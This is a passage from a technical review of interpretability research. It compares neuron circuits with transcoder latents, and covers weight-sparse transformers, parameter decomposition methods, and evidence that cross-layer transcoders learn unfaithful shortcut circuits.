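The number of edges is a bigger problem for readability than the number of neurons. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which allow up to 500,000 edges per sentence, and removed the weakest edges. They had to keep about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. That is too many for anyone to follow, though a patient person could read through 200 neurons. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too big for a person to interpret easily, and that neurons need grouping just as latents do.

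### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a behaviour that Anthropic researchers had already explained with a CLT. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic's graph had the same six categories, although both the model and the units were different.

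To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the way their labels suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

One "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, also had a consistent effect across 50 such questions. In most of them, changing its activation alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the model has a separate step from state to capital, and that a single neuron contributes a lot to it.

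The case study is weaker evidence that neuron circuits are readable. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and those neurons are only 9% of the circuit. They had also removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every dataset at many token positions. Leaving out always-active neurons is reasonable if the aim is to explain what is special about a task, but someone still has to decide which ones those are. Steering shows that the chosen groups matter, but not that they are enough to produce the answer.

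### Latents that copy neurons

If neurons and latents give circuits of similar size, it may be because many latents are neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this in 13 open transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Shabalin and Piotrowski first split each gated neuron in two, because its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. When g is large and positive, the activation is roughly g × u, so a strongly positive activation responds mainly to the sum of the neuron's rows in U and G, and a strongly negative one to their difference. Each half of the neuron therefore has one read direction and one write direction. A latent counts as a match if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They call such latents "neuron features".

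Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the latents match a neuron, but these matching latents account for 63.8% of all latent activations. The neuron's activation usually predicts almost perfectly when its matching latent is active, although the latent is active only about a third as often as the neuron.

They are common in attribution graphs too, especially in later layers. The table gives the share of latent nodes that match a neuron when each graph keeps the 25 most influential latents per token:

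| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 16% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 30% | 72% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 22% | 63% | 53% |

In late layers, a transcoder graph and a neuron graph often contain the same nodes with different labels, but in early layers most nodes in the transcoder graph don't correspond to a single neuron.

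### Do the other latents mean anything?

Dictionaries are meant to find features that the model spreads over many neurons. A latent that matches no neuron might be one of these features, but Shabalin and Piotrowski give several reasons to doubt that most such latents are.

Transcoder latents often fail to reappear when training is repeated from different random starting weights. In pairs of transcoders trained this way on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, only 22,000 of about a million latents had a close match in the other transcoder. The layer itself has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, so a transcoder about 50 times larger produced only slightly more stable latents than the layer has neurons. At most of the transcoder sizes tested, more than half of the stable latents matched neurons.

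The latents that don't match neurons also add little to an account of how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a slight change in each input on each output. In layer 22, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The latents that match neurons had the same similarity on their own, while all the others together had a similarity of only about 0.05.

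Many of the other latents had also hardly moved from their random starting directions during training. Their median similarity to those directions was 0.48, compared with nearly 0 for the latents that match neurons. If a latent's direction depends mostly on chance, we learn little about the model from a circuit that includes it. Based on this evidence, Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that dictionaries can resolve superposition among the neurons of one layer. They are more hopeful about features shared between layers, and suggest handling these by grouping neurons into supernodes.

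The pattern is clearest in transcoders that keep a fixed number of latents active per token, and their own results include a serious exception. In a transcoder trained with JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, about 67,000 latents reappeared in a second training run, but only 13,000 latents matched neurons. At least 54,000 latents were therefore stable without matching a neuron, which the researchers have not explained. Most of the active latents in a JumpReLU transcoder also moved well away from their starting directions. The case against latents that match no neuron may therefore apply mainly to one training method.

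A study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B had similarly mixed results. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In one transcoder for that layer, 87 latents write to the same part of the output. Ablating all of them reduced accuracy to 30.6%, but ablating only the 63 that closely match neurons reduced it to 75.2%. The other 24 had no noticeable effect when ablated alone, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training. But the much larger drop from ablating all 87 suggests that those 24 matter when the other 63 are also ablated.

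Transcoder latents are clearly better than neurons at recognising particular phrases. The researchers took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and looked for the neuron and the latent in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B that best detected each one. The text that most strongly activated the latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the text that most strongly activated the neuron almost never did. In a smaller example, Gemma 3 4B represents the colour red with three layer-22 neurons that each respond to other things as well, while the transcoder has cleaner "red" latents that combine two to four neurons. Neurons are therefore a poor choice for a circuit that depends on such features, provided the model uses these features as units, which Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure about.

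### Why the comparisons disagree

Anthropic's comparison favours dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues kept only neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold and found that these neurons did worse than transcoders on every metric, including how accurately they reproduced the MLPs' outputs and how closely the resulting model's predictions matched the original's. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the comparison on Gemma 3 4B and got the same result. In their test, the neurons' error in reproducing the MLP outputs was larger than the variance of those outputs, so always predicting the average output would have been more accurate.

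But the researchers easily repaired part of the deficit by training one linear map per layer to correct the output of the selected neurons. The model's predictions were then closer to the original's than they were with transcoders, although the MLP outputs remained much less accurate. Neurons with this correction are therefore the better choice if predictions matter more, and some of what transcoders reconstruct seems to have little influence on behaviour. The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers trained the maps partly to match the original's predictions and gave the transcoders no such correction.

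The method of selecting neurons also matters. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 10 and adds 0.01 logits to the right answer per unit of activation, for a contribution of 0.1 logits. Another has an activation of 1 and adds 0.5 logits per unit, so it contributes 0.5. A threshold on activation might keep only the first neuron, while attribution ranks the second higher. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not try their own tracing algorithm on neurons, so the two groups' results don't directly contradict each other.

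The tasks differ even more. Ameisen and colleagues wanted a sparse substitute for all the MLPs on any text. In the agreement test, the circuit only has to preserve the difference between two verb forms, in sentences built from a few templates. A small set of neurons could do that well and still be a bad substitute for the whole model. In Llama, many of the neurons that matter most for agreement are in the last few layers, at the word just before the verb, where neurons and latents are likely to coincide. A task that relies on recognising phrases in early layers could favour latents.

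Attribution graphs don't settle the dispute either. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3, but did no worse than graphs built from transcoders that keep a fixed number of latents active. How neurons compare with latents therefore depends partly on which transcoders are used. Arora and colleagues' claim of equal sparsity is well supported for subject-verb agreement, but not for language in general.

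### Can anyone label the neurons?

A circuit of 200 neurons explains little if nobody can say what the neurons represent. Arora and colleagues used automatic descriptions of each neuron. One language model had proposed 20 candidates per neuron, and a second had picked the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. In the agreement circuit, these descriptions often failed to capture what the neurons contributed to the task. One layer-17 neuron activates positively on plural nouns in several languages, which is what the task requires, but its description for positive activations mentions "words indicating qualities or categories". The researchers found its role by reading the examples themselves.

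Other neurons have a clear role in the task but a less clear one elsewhere. The neuron with the highest score at the subject noun activates negatively on plural subjects in English. Its positive activations are mostly on plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. A label that covered both would be accurate but would not help anyone understand English agreement.

Arithmetic allows a stricter check, because one can compare each neuron with the correct property of every sum. Arora and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each possible last digit of the answer, they found at least one neuron whose attribution score separated sums ending in that digit from the rest with at least 90% reliability. As a control, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which should play no part in decimal addition, and found none.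 Yet the description of the neuron for sums ending in 7 is about years in discussions of US presidents and history. Its examples, 2017 and 1797, both end in 7, but the description doesn't mention this pattern.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how recognisable neurons are without relying on descriptions. They showed a language model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked which unit a further passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range of activations. In a circuit, a neuron can have a large effect on a prompt that activates it only moderately, and a label based on its strongest activations may be wrong for that prompt.

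Labels can still be good enough to guide an intervention. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons behind the distress that Gemma 3 27B expresses when users repeatedly reject its answers to impossible puzzles. They traced the neurons directly affected by a "distress" direction in the residual stream. A language model then kept 41 neurons because the text that activated them most and the words they promoted seemed related to emotion, such as apologies and regret. Reversing and amplifying these neurons' outputs reduced the share of conversations with high distress ratings from 66% to 31%, without changing scores on two general benchmarks. Shabalin and Piotrowski report no result for the neurons that the language model rejected, so it is unclear how much of the effect depended on the labels rather than the tracing.

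## The case for making the weights sparse instead

Circuits of neurons and circuits of latents both tend to have too many edges, as in the agreement circuit of Arora and colleagues. Sparse activations limit the number of nodes on a given input, but not the number of connections. A latent typically depends slightly on many earlier latents, and these weak connections can add up. If one earlier latent contributes 1 to a later latent and 500 others contribute 0.004 each, the 500 together contribute 2. A graph that keeps only the strongest edge leaves out two thirds of the total contribution.

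Some researchers conclude that the connections must also be sparse, and that training has to enforce this. The most direct way is to train a new model with very few connections.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Each step updates all the weights before this cut, so a zeroed weight can return if its update is large enough. Training starts with every weight in use, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The researchers also limited activations mildly, allowing about one in four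 to be nonzero.

In a dense model whose residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, or channels, a neuron can read from all of them. If only one weight in 100 is nonzero, it reads from about 20. Spreading a feature over many channels then takes many of the few nonzero weights, because every neuron that uses the feature needs one for each channel. Single channels can also carry meaning, because rotating the stream's axes would fill the sparse matrices with nonzero weights. Channels in an ordinary transformer have no particular reason to be meaningful on their own.

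To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They gave every node an on-off switch, where a node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or one block's reading or writing of a residual channel. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training data. An optimiser then adjusts the switches to minimise

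task loss + k × (number of nodes left on)

and the researchers keep the smallest circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The switches have the same settings for every prompt and token, so the circuit, unlike an attribution graph, describes the whole task.

On average across the tasks, these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task. However, the researchers rescaled and shifted each pruned circuit's output to correct its confidence, and they were unsure whether this was legitimate. Mean ablation is also a fairly lenient test. In early experiments, circuits were much less robust to replacing the other nodes' values with real values from other text.

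### A circuit with nine edges

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for the researchers to draw all of it.

In the first MLP, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, single or double. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Much later in the model, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark. The circuit therefore explains why the head attends to the opening mark, which attribution graphs do not. The head's query at the end of the string hardly varies, and replacing it with a constant on all text did less than a fifth as much damage as removing it.

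The two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. With so few edges, a researcher might be able to find the circuit by following the weights, without a task to guide the search. But not all the nodes keep the same meaning on ordinary training text.

Gao and colleagues analysed three circuits by hand and chose them because they looked simple. Each took about a day, including the time spent manually removing nodes that the optimiser had not switched off.

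### Counting brackets, and two layers doing one job

The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head averages the signal over the preceding tokens. A later head applies a threshold to the average. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.15. In a ten-token context, a flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model answers correctly.

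If this description is right, the model should make two particular mistakes. In a context of 40 tokens, the nested list gives only 0.05, so the model should treat it as flat. Extra opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should make the model treat that list as nested. Gao and colleagues found both errors in the unpruned model, which is better evidence for the description than a high faithfulness score would be.

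In the bracket circuit, attention layers 2 and 3 also share a feature, since both write to the channel that encodes the depth of the list. To see whether layer 3 contributes anything new, the researchers replaced what it writes with a linear function of what layer 2 writes. This raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set layer 3's contribution to zero. Layer 3 therefore mostly amplifies layer 2's signal, so the researchers removed layer 3's contribution and strengthened layer 2's. They warn that rescaling nodes in this way can hide superposition if the layers compute different things.

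This circuit would be hard to find without a task. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models.

### What sparsity costs

At a fixed size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

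The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because of the hardware. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but irregularly scattered weights have to use its general-purpose units, which can perform only about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers do not expect models of this kind to ever match the most capable dense ones.

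### Sparse neurons with ordinary weights

Making only the neurons sparse takes less compute than making the weights sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model with dense weights on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations stay on at each token.

The sparse model's neurons are much easier to describe than those of a dense model. A language model wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, 61% for a dense model with the same loss, and 67% for a dense model with equally wide MLPs.

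After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Korznikov and colleagues found an 11-neuron circuit for this prediction with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. They calculated both as simple ratios of probabilities, so the circuit alone gives "eat" about 94%, and the model without it gives about 19%. Ablating 11 random neurons changed almost nothing. Some neurons in the circuit respond to the last few words, and others respond to a character's hunger. Those in later layers promote "eat".

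For 14 of 15 further prompts, the circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons. The median circuit, counting the first prompt, had 12 neurons. Completeness was less consistent. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but ablating them left the word with 90% of its original probability, so other neurons must support the same answer.

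These circuits are small partly because the search has few neurons to choose from. At most 40 are active on any token, or about 400 across the ten words about Jack. The researchers also selected and scored each circuit on the same prompt. The circuits have few nodes, but every neuron can still connect to every channel of the stream, so the model doesn't solve the problem of edges.

It is mainly useful for testing other methods, because the true units of each MLP are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of latents and of active latents. The transcoder's decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.71 to the closest true neurons, compared with 0.46 for the SAE's. Even under these favourable conditions, the transcoder recovered the neurons only approximately.

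### Does a dense model work the same way?

The main objection to specially trained models is that an ordinary model may solve the same task differently. A nine-edge circuit for closing strings shows that a transformer can close strings with nine edges, but GPT-2 may do it differently.

Gao and colleagues have indirect evidence that sparse and dense models are alike. The two kinds of model do poorly on the same tokens about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds. That is weak evidence about mechanisms, since some tokens are hard for any model to predict. The bracket errors are more informative, because the researchers predicted them from the sparse circuit. Dense models of similar ability also made these errors on long lists, which suggests that they too average over the context. But a different circuit that also uses an average could produce the same error.

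For a more direct comparison, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. Before every attention and MLP block, one bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. The training loss penalises translation errors. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's output and the output of hybrids, in which one model processes the early layers and a bridge passes the result to the other model for the remaining layers.

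A change to one node in the sparse model then corresponds to a change in the dense model's activations. The researchers took the sparse channel that encodes the type of quotation mark and calculated how its value differs between single and double marks. They then mapped this difference through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations on a double-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, editing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a smaller effect in the expected direction.

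The two tests show that the bridges can find directions that matter to the dense model, but not that the dense model computes those directions with the sparse circuit. The bridges match the models only at the boundaries between blocks, so the computation within each block could still differ. Both results come from four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary.

Korznikov and colleagues show that two networks can compute nearly the same function with very different internal arrangements. They trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs. The dense version kept its error below 8% of the variance, but it spread the work of each sparse neuron over about 20 of its own, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 sparse ones. The mixing was systematic, since a dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it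 mixed. If ordinary models are compressed in the same way, a sparse model could be a good guide to the features they use. But this dense MLP learned from a sparse one, whereas an ordinary model learns from text and may not correspond to any sparse network.

### Penalising connections between latents

One can also leave the original model as it is and make the connections sparse in its replacement. Sparsely connected CLTs do this with a mask on the global weights between latents:

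input to latent t = Σ over earlier latents s of M(s,t) × V(s,t) × zₛ

V(s,t) is the global weight from s to t. The mask M(s,t) is either 0 or 1, so two latents are either connected on every input or never connected. Training penalises the number of ones, which should remove the interference weights between latents that are never active together. If this works, the result is one circuit for all inputs.

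During training, the dictionaries run in two modes. In the ordinary mode, they read the original model's activations, which keeps them close to what the model does. In the masked mode, each latent receives only the first layer's input and the contributions of the earlier latents it is connected to. SAEs on the attention outputs cover what the heads write, but the attention patterns still come from the original model.

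An early experiment on Pythia-70M had mixed results. With a median of about 100 connections per latent, many latents and their connections made sense. One latent was active on capitalised words after "of". Others had no recognisable pattern. Allowing more connections reduced the reconstruction error, but even with no connections masked, it stayed well above that of ordinary dictionaries because errors in early layers carry over to later ones. Many latents also stopped activating, which seems to be a separate training fault. The experimenter doubted that the circuits gave much more insight than a list of the largest weights between ordinary dictionaries, and expected an obvious benefit only with fewer than about 20 connections per latent.

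Feature splitting makes it hard to keep the number of connections small, because a latent that should depend on a single "animal" latent may need separate connections to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others.

Memory is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. The mask needs an entry for every pair of latents in different dictionaries, so its size grows with the square of both the number of latents per dictionary and the number of layers. A six-layer model with two dictionaries per layer has 66 pairs of dictionaries. With 10,000 latents in each dictionary, the mask needs 6.6 billion entries, about 100 times as many as Pythia-70M has parameters. One could instead store entries only for each latent's thousand or so most likely connections, but the experiment did not test this.

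### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an existing model into parts, so it needs neither a specially trained model nor a replacement model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives three conditions for a good split: the parts should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any input, and each should be as simple as possible.

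This could suit distributed features well, because a part can cross the boundaries between neurons, heads or layers. If layers 3 to 6 each add a quarter of the plural-subject direction, one part could include the relevant weights from all four. In principle, the shared computation would then appear as a single node in the circuit, with all its weights still visible.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, worked only on very small models. The stochastic version ablates parts at random to test whether they are necessary. It scales better, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that it is less sensitive to training settings. Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the stochastic version to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that repeats earlier sequences, and found parts for concepts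 such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2 small.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to decompose a full language model, using a version they call adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V, and writes another, U. A separate network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at each token, giving it a value g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a number m that can lie anywhere between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. If g is 0, removing any fraction of it should leave the model's output unchanged. The remainder Δ always has a g of 0. The training objective has five terms:

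loss = β₁ × (output error with the most damaging choice of m)
 + β₂ × (output error with a random choice of m)
 + β₃ × (total of gᵖ)
 + β₄ × (penalty for being necessary on many tokens)
 + β₅ × (size of Δ)

The constants β set the balance between the terms, and p is a small positive power. Output error is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. The fourth term makes the method less likely to merge two unrelated computations that happen to fit into one subcomponent.

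The first term is the main difference from the stochastic version, and it addresses a weakness of ordinary circuit tests. Suppose one subcomponent raises the right answer's logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that ablates everything outside the circuit would allow a researcher to leave both out. VPD searches for the most damaging combination of removals. Removing only the first subcomponent lowers the logit by 2, so VPD treats both as necessary. It should therefore keep the opposing components that Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu found in intact models.

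### What the parts look like

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model that they had trained in the ordinary way. It split 24 weight matrices into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. The model's loss was 2.72 with all the subcomponents, compared with 2.71 for the original, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the necessary ones, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training, so the subcomponents that the method discards still contain a good deal of what the model learned.

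Resistance to damaging ablations was also limited. The divergence from the original's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the output no longer resembled the original's. The researchers argue that complete resistance would not be desirable, but the method's guarantee depends on how long the search runs.

VPD predicted text better than transcoders trained in the usual way, for a given number of active units. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained all the methods on the same objectives. VPD showed less feature splitting, and its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as latents.

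The attention results are the most relevant to distributed features. Attention subcomponents usually span several heads, and many have a specific role. For example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". A graph with heads as nodes would show this computation only as a small part of what several heads do.

The case for merging whole layers is much less developed. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so a computation spread across layers 3 to 6 still needs at least four subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues provide a way to cluster subcomponents from different matrices, but they rarely used it because most subcomponents made sense on their own. Whether the clusters recover computations spread across layers is therefore largely untested.

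### From four layers to Qwen

The team considered the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", according to a narration of their announcement by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). A later comparison casts doubt on this. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested VPD on one weight matrix from each of three pretrained models. They compared it with their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), and with a transcoder, which they treat as a form of parameter decomposition.

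The interpretability score is how often a language model picks the odd one out of five passages, four on which one part is active and one on which a different part is active. Guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

On the two larger models, VPD did barely better than guessing, if at all. Cao and colleagues attribute this to its training signal, which comes from the model's final output and passes back through every later layer. ASPD trains each part to reproduce the output of the matrix it belongs to. Adding a similar term to VPD raised its scores only slightly. The people who ran VPD were proposing a rival method, and a team with more experience of VPD might have found better settings.

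ASPD achieves its scores by giving up some of the advantages of parameter decomposition. An SAE-like encoder selects which parts are active, so splitting and absorption could return. Its objective doesn't require the parts to add up to the original weights or to withstand arbitrary ablations. Direct edits still worked well. In Qwen, removing the parts most strongly linked to one feature concentrated the change on that feature 6.7 times as much as removing random parts did, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

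Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and looked for the indirect-object circuit. They found parts for most of the known types of head and traced connections between them. Deleting one query part and one key part from a head strongly suppressed the attention pattern that normally keeps the model from repeating the wrong name. But some parts were less specific than the task requires. For example, one represents "the token after a name", but the circuit needs "the token after John".

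Qwen-3-8B appears to be the largest model tested with parameter decomposition as of September 2026, but the test covered only one attention matrix, in layer 17. A circuit needs connections between matrices, so GPT-2 small is still the largest model for which these methods have produced a circuit.

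## Does merging layers hide steps the model takes?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can merge layers that repeat one another, which shortens the graph and loses little information. It can also merge layers that perform different steps in sequence, and the graph then omits an intermediate result the model computed. The seven Copenhagen latents seem to repeat one another, but the Denmark latents that disappeared with them may have represented an intermediate result.

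In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) calls a sparse replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the part it replaces. Different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list, so matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms. The faithfulness score for circuits, by contrast, measures only how much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces.

### A circuit with a missing step

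Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network whose mechanism they knew because they had set every weight by hand. It computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers. Layer 0 has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

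Layer 1 has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when the first XOR is true, g + h is 1 exactly when the second is true, and i is 1 only when both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own axis in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

A CLT with 32 latents per layer was trained on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight latents in layer 0 and none in layer 1. Four of the eight each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, such as (1, −1, 1, −1), and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values.

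In the real network, the answer depends on e, f, g and h. Setting all four to zero before layer 1 reads them makes i equal to ReLU(−1) = 0 on every input. But a circuit drawn from this CLT runs straight from the inputs to the answer, and the four features look like by-products.

Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything, but they kept both steps. The layer-1 transcoder learned nonzero input weights only for e, f, g and h, although it could have read a, b, c and d instead, since they are still in the residual stream at that point. Layer 1 did need some active latents, because a per-layer latent in layer 0 cannot write to layer 1's output.

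### Why training rewards the shortcut

The shortcut is cheap because the sparsity penalty measures all of a latent's vectors joined into one. If a latent writes k vectors of equal length r, the joined vector has length

√(r² + r² + … + r²) = r√k

The penalty on a latent that writes to nine layers is therefore based on a length of 3r, while nine separate latents of the same strength would have a total length of 9r. Each added vector increases the length by less than the one before, from 0.41r for the second to 0.17r for the ninth. Once the tanh in the penalty has levelled off, further vectors add almost nothing to the penalty. In CLTs that instead keep a fixed number of latents active, a latent takes up one place in that number however many layers it writes to.

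In the toy network, some latents in layer 0 have to be active anyway to reconstruct e, f, g and h. Giving one of them a second vector, for layer 1, raises its length from r to 1.41r, while activating a separate latent in layer 1 would raise the total to 2r. The shortcut therefore incurs a smaller penalty and reconstructs the outputs equally well, and nothing in the training objective rewards keeping the intermediate step. The same difference in penalty makes CLTs good at merging repeated features, so simply removing it would lose that benefit.

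The shortcut is limited by what a latent can compute in one step, since it only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with addition. If a single latent reads two numbers and is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because its combined input is the same for both pairs of sums. No latent can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so a CLT needs intermediate latents for particular combinations.

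A CLT can get round this limit with a lookup table, but such tables grow quickly. The toy function suits a lookup table about as well as any function could, since it has only four true inputs to list and the real circuit uses five neurons. With ten XOR pairs instead of two, the table would need 1,024 latents for the true inputs, while the two-step circuit would need 21 neurons. A CLT with millions of latents would have room for 1,024, but twenty pairs would take over a million. Lange and colleagues accept that richer inputs might make lookup tables impractical and force a CLT to keep more of the real steps.

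### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues tested the incentive's predicted effect, that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would rely too heavily on early latents. They trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active in each. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly to keep the comparison fair, had similar numbers of active latents in every layer.

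The Gemma-2-2B experiment used transcoders that other groups had published. It added up the positive edges leading to the model's top next token, layer by layer, across 60 prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the running total grew roughly evenly with depth. With the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1. Different groups made the two sets of transcoders, so differences in training may explain some of this contrast.

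Either skipping steps or harmless merging would produce both patterns. If layer 0 computes a feature and the next ten layers only maintain it, a good CLT should represent it with one early latent, and the counts would look the same. The researchers acknowledge this and call the evidence indirect.

The pattern also varies between models. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. For each token, these CLTs keep the 360 highest-scoring latents across all layers. Layer 16 received the most, 14.4 on average, and the middle layers generally received many because they are the hardest to reconstruct. A CLT trained with JumpReLU had a wider spread, from 1.35 to 28.5 active latents per layer, and also peaked at layer 16. A collapse into layer 0 therefore seems unlikely in this model. But layer 3 still received 13.8 latents, more than its low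 error would suggest, while layer 36 received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues explain the early excess as Lange and colleagues do: an early latent can write to many later layers but counts as only one active latent. The scoring rule may add to the excess, because it multiplies a latent's activation by the length of its joined vector. A latent that writes equally to nine layers therefore scores three times as high as one that writes to a single layer.

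Empty layers can be prevented by requiring a CLT to use exactly ten latents in every layer. In one comparison, a CLT with this constraint left 27.6% of the variance unexplained, only slightly more than the 27.1% for a CLT that could allocate its latents freely. Its replacement score was also lower, at 0.577 against 0.617. Neither figure shows whether the circuits are faithful, because a layer can have latents without capturing the right step, and a replacement score can rise because steps have vanished.

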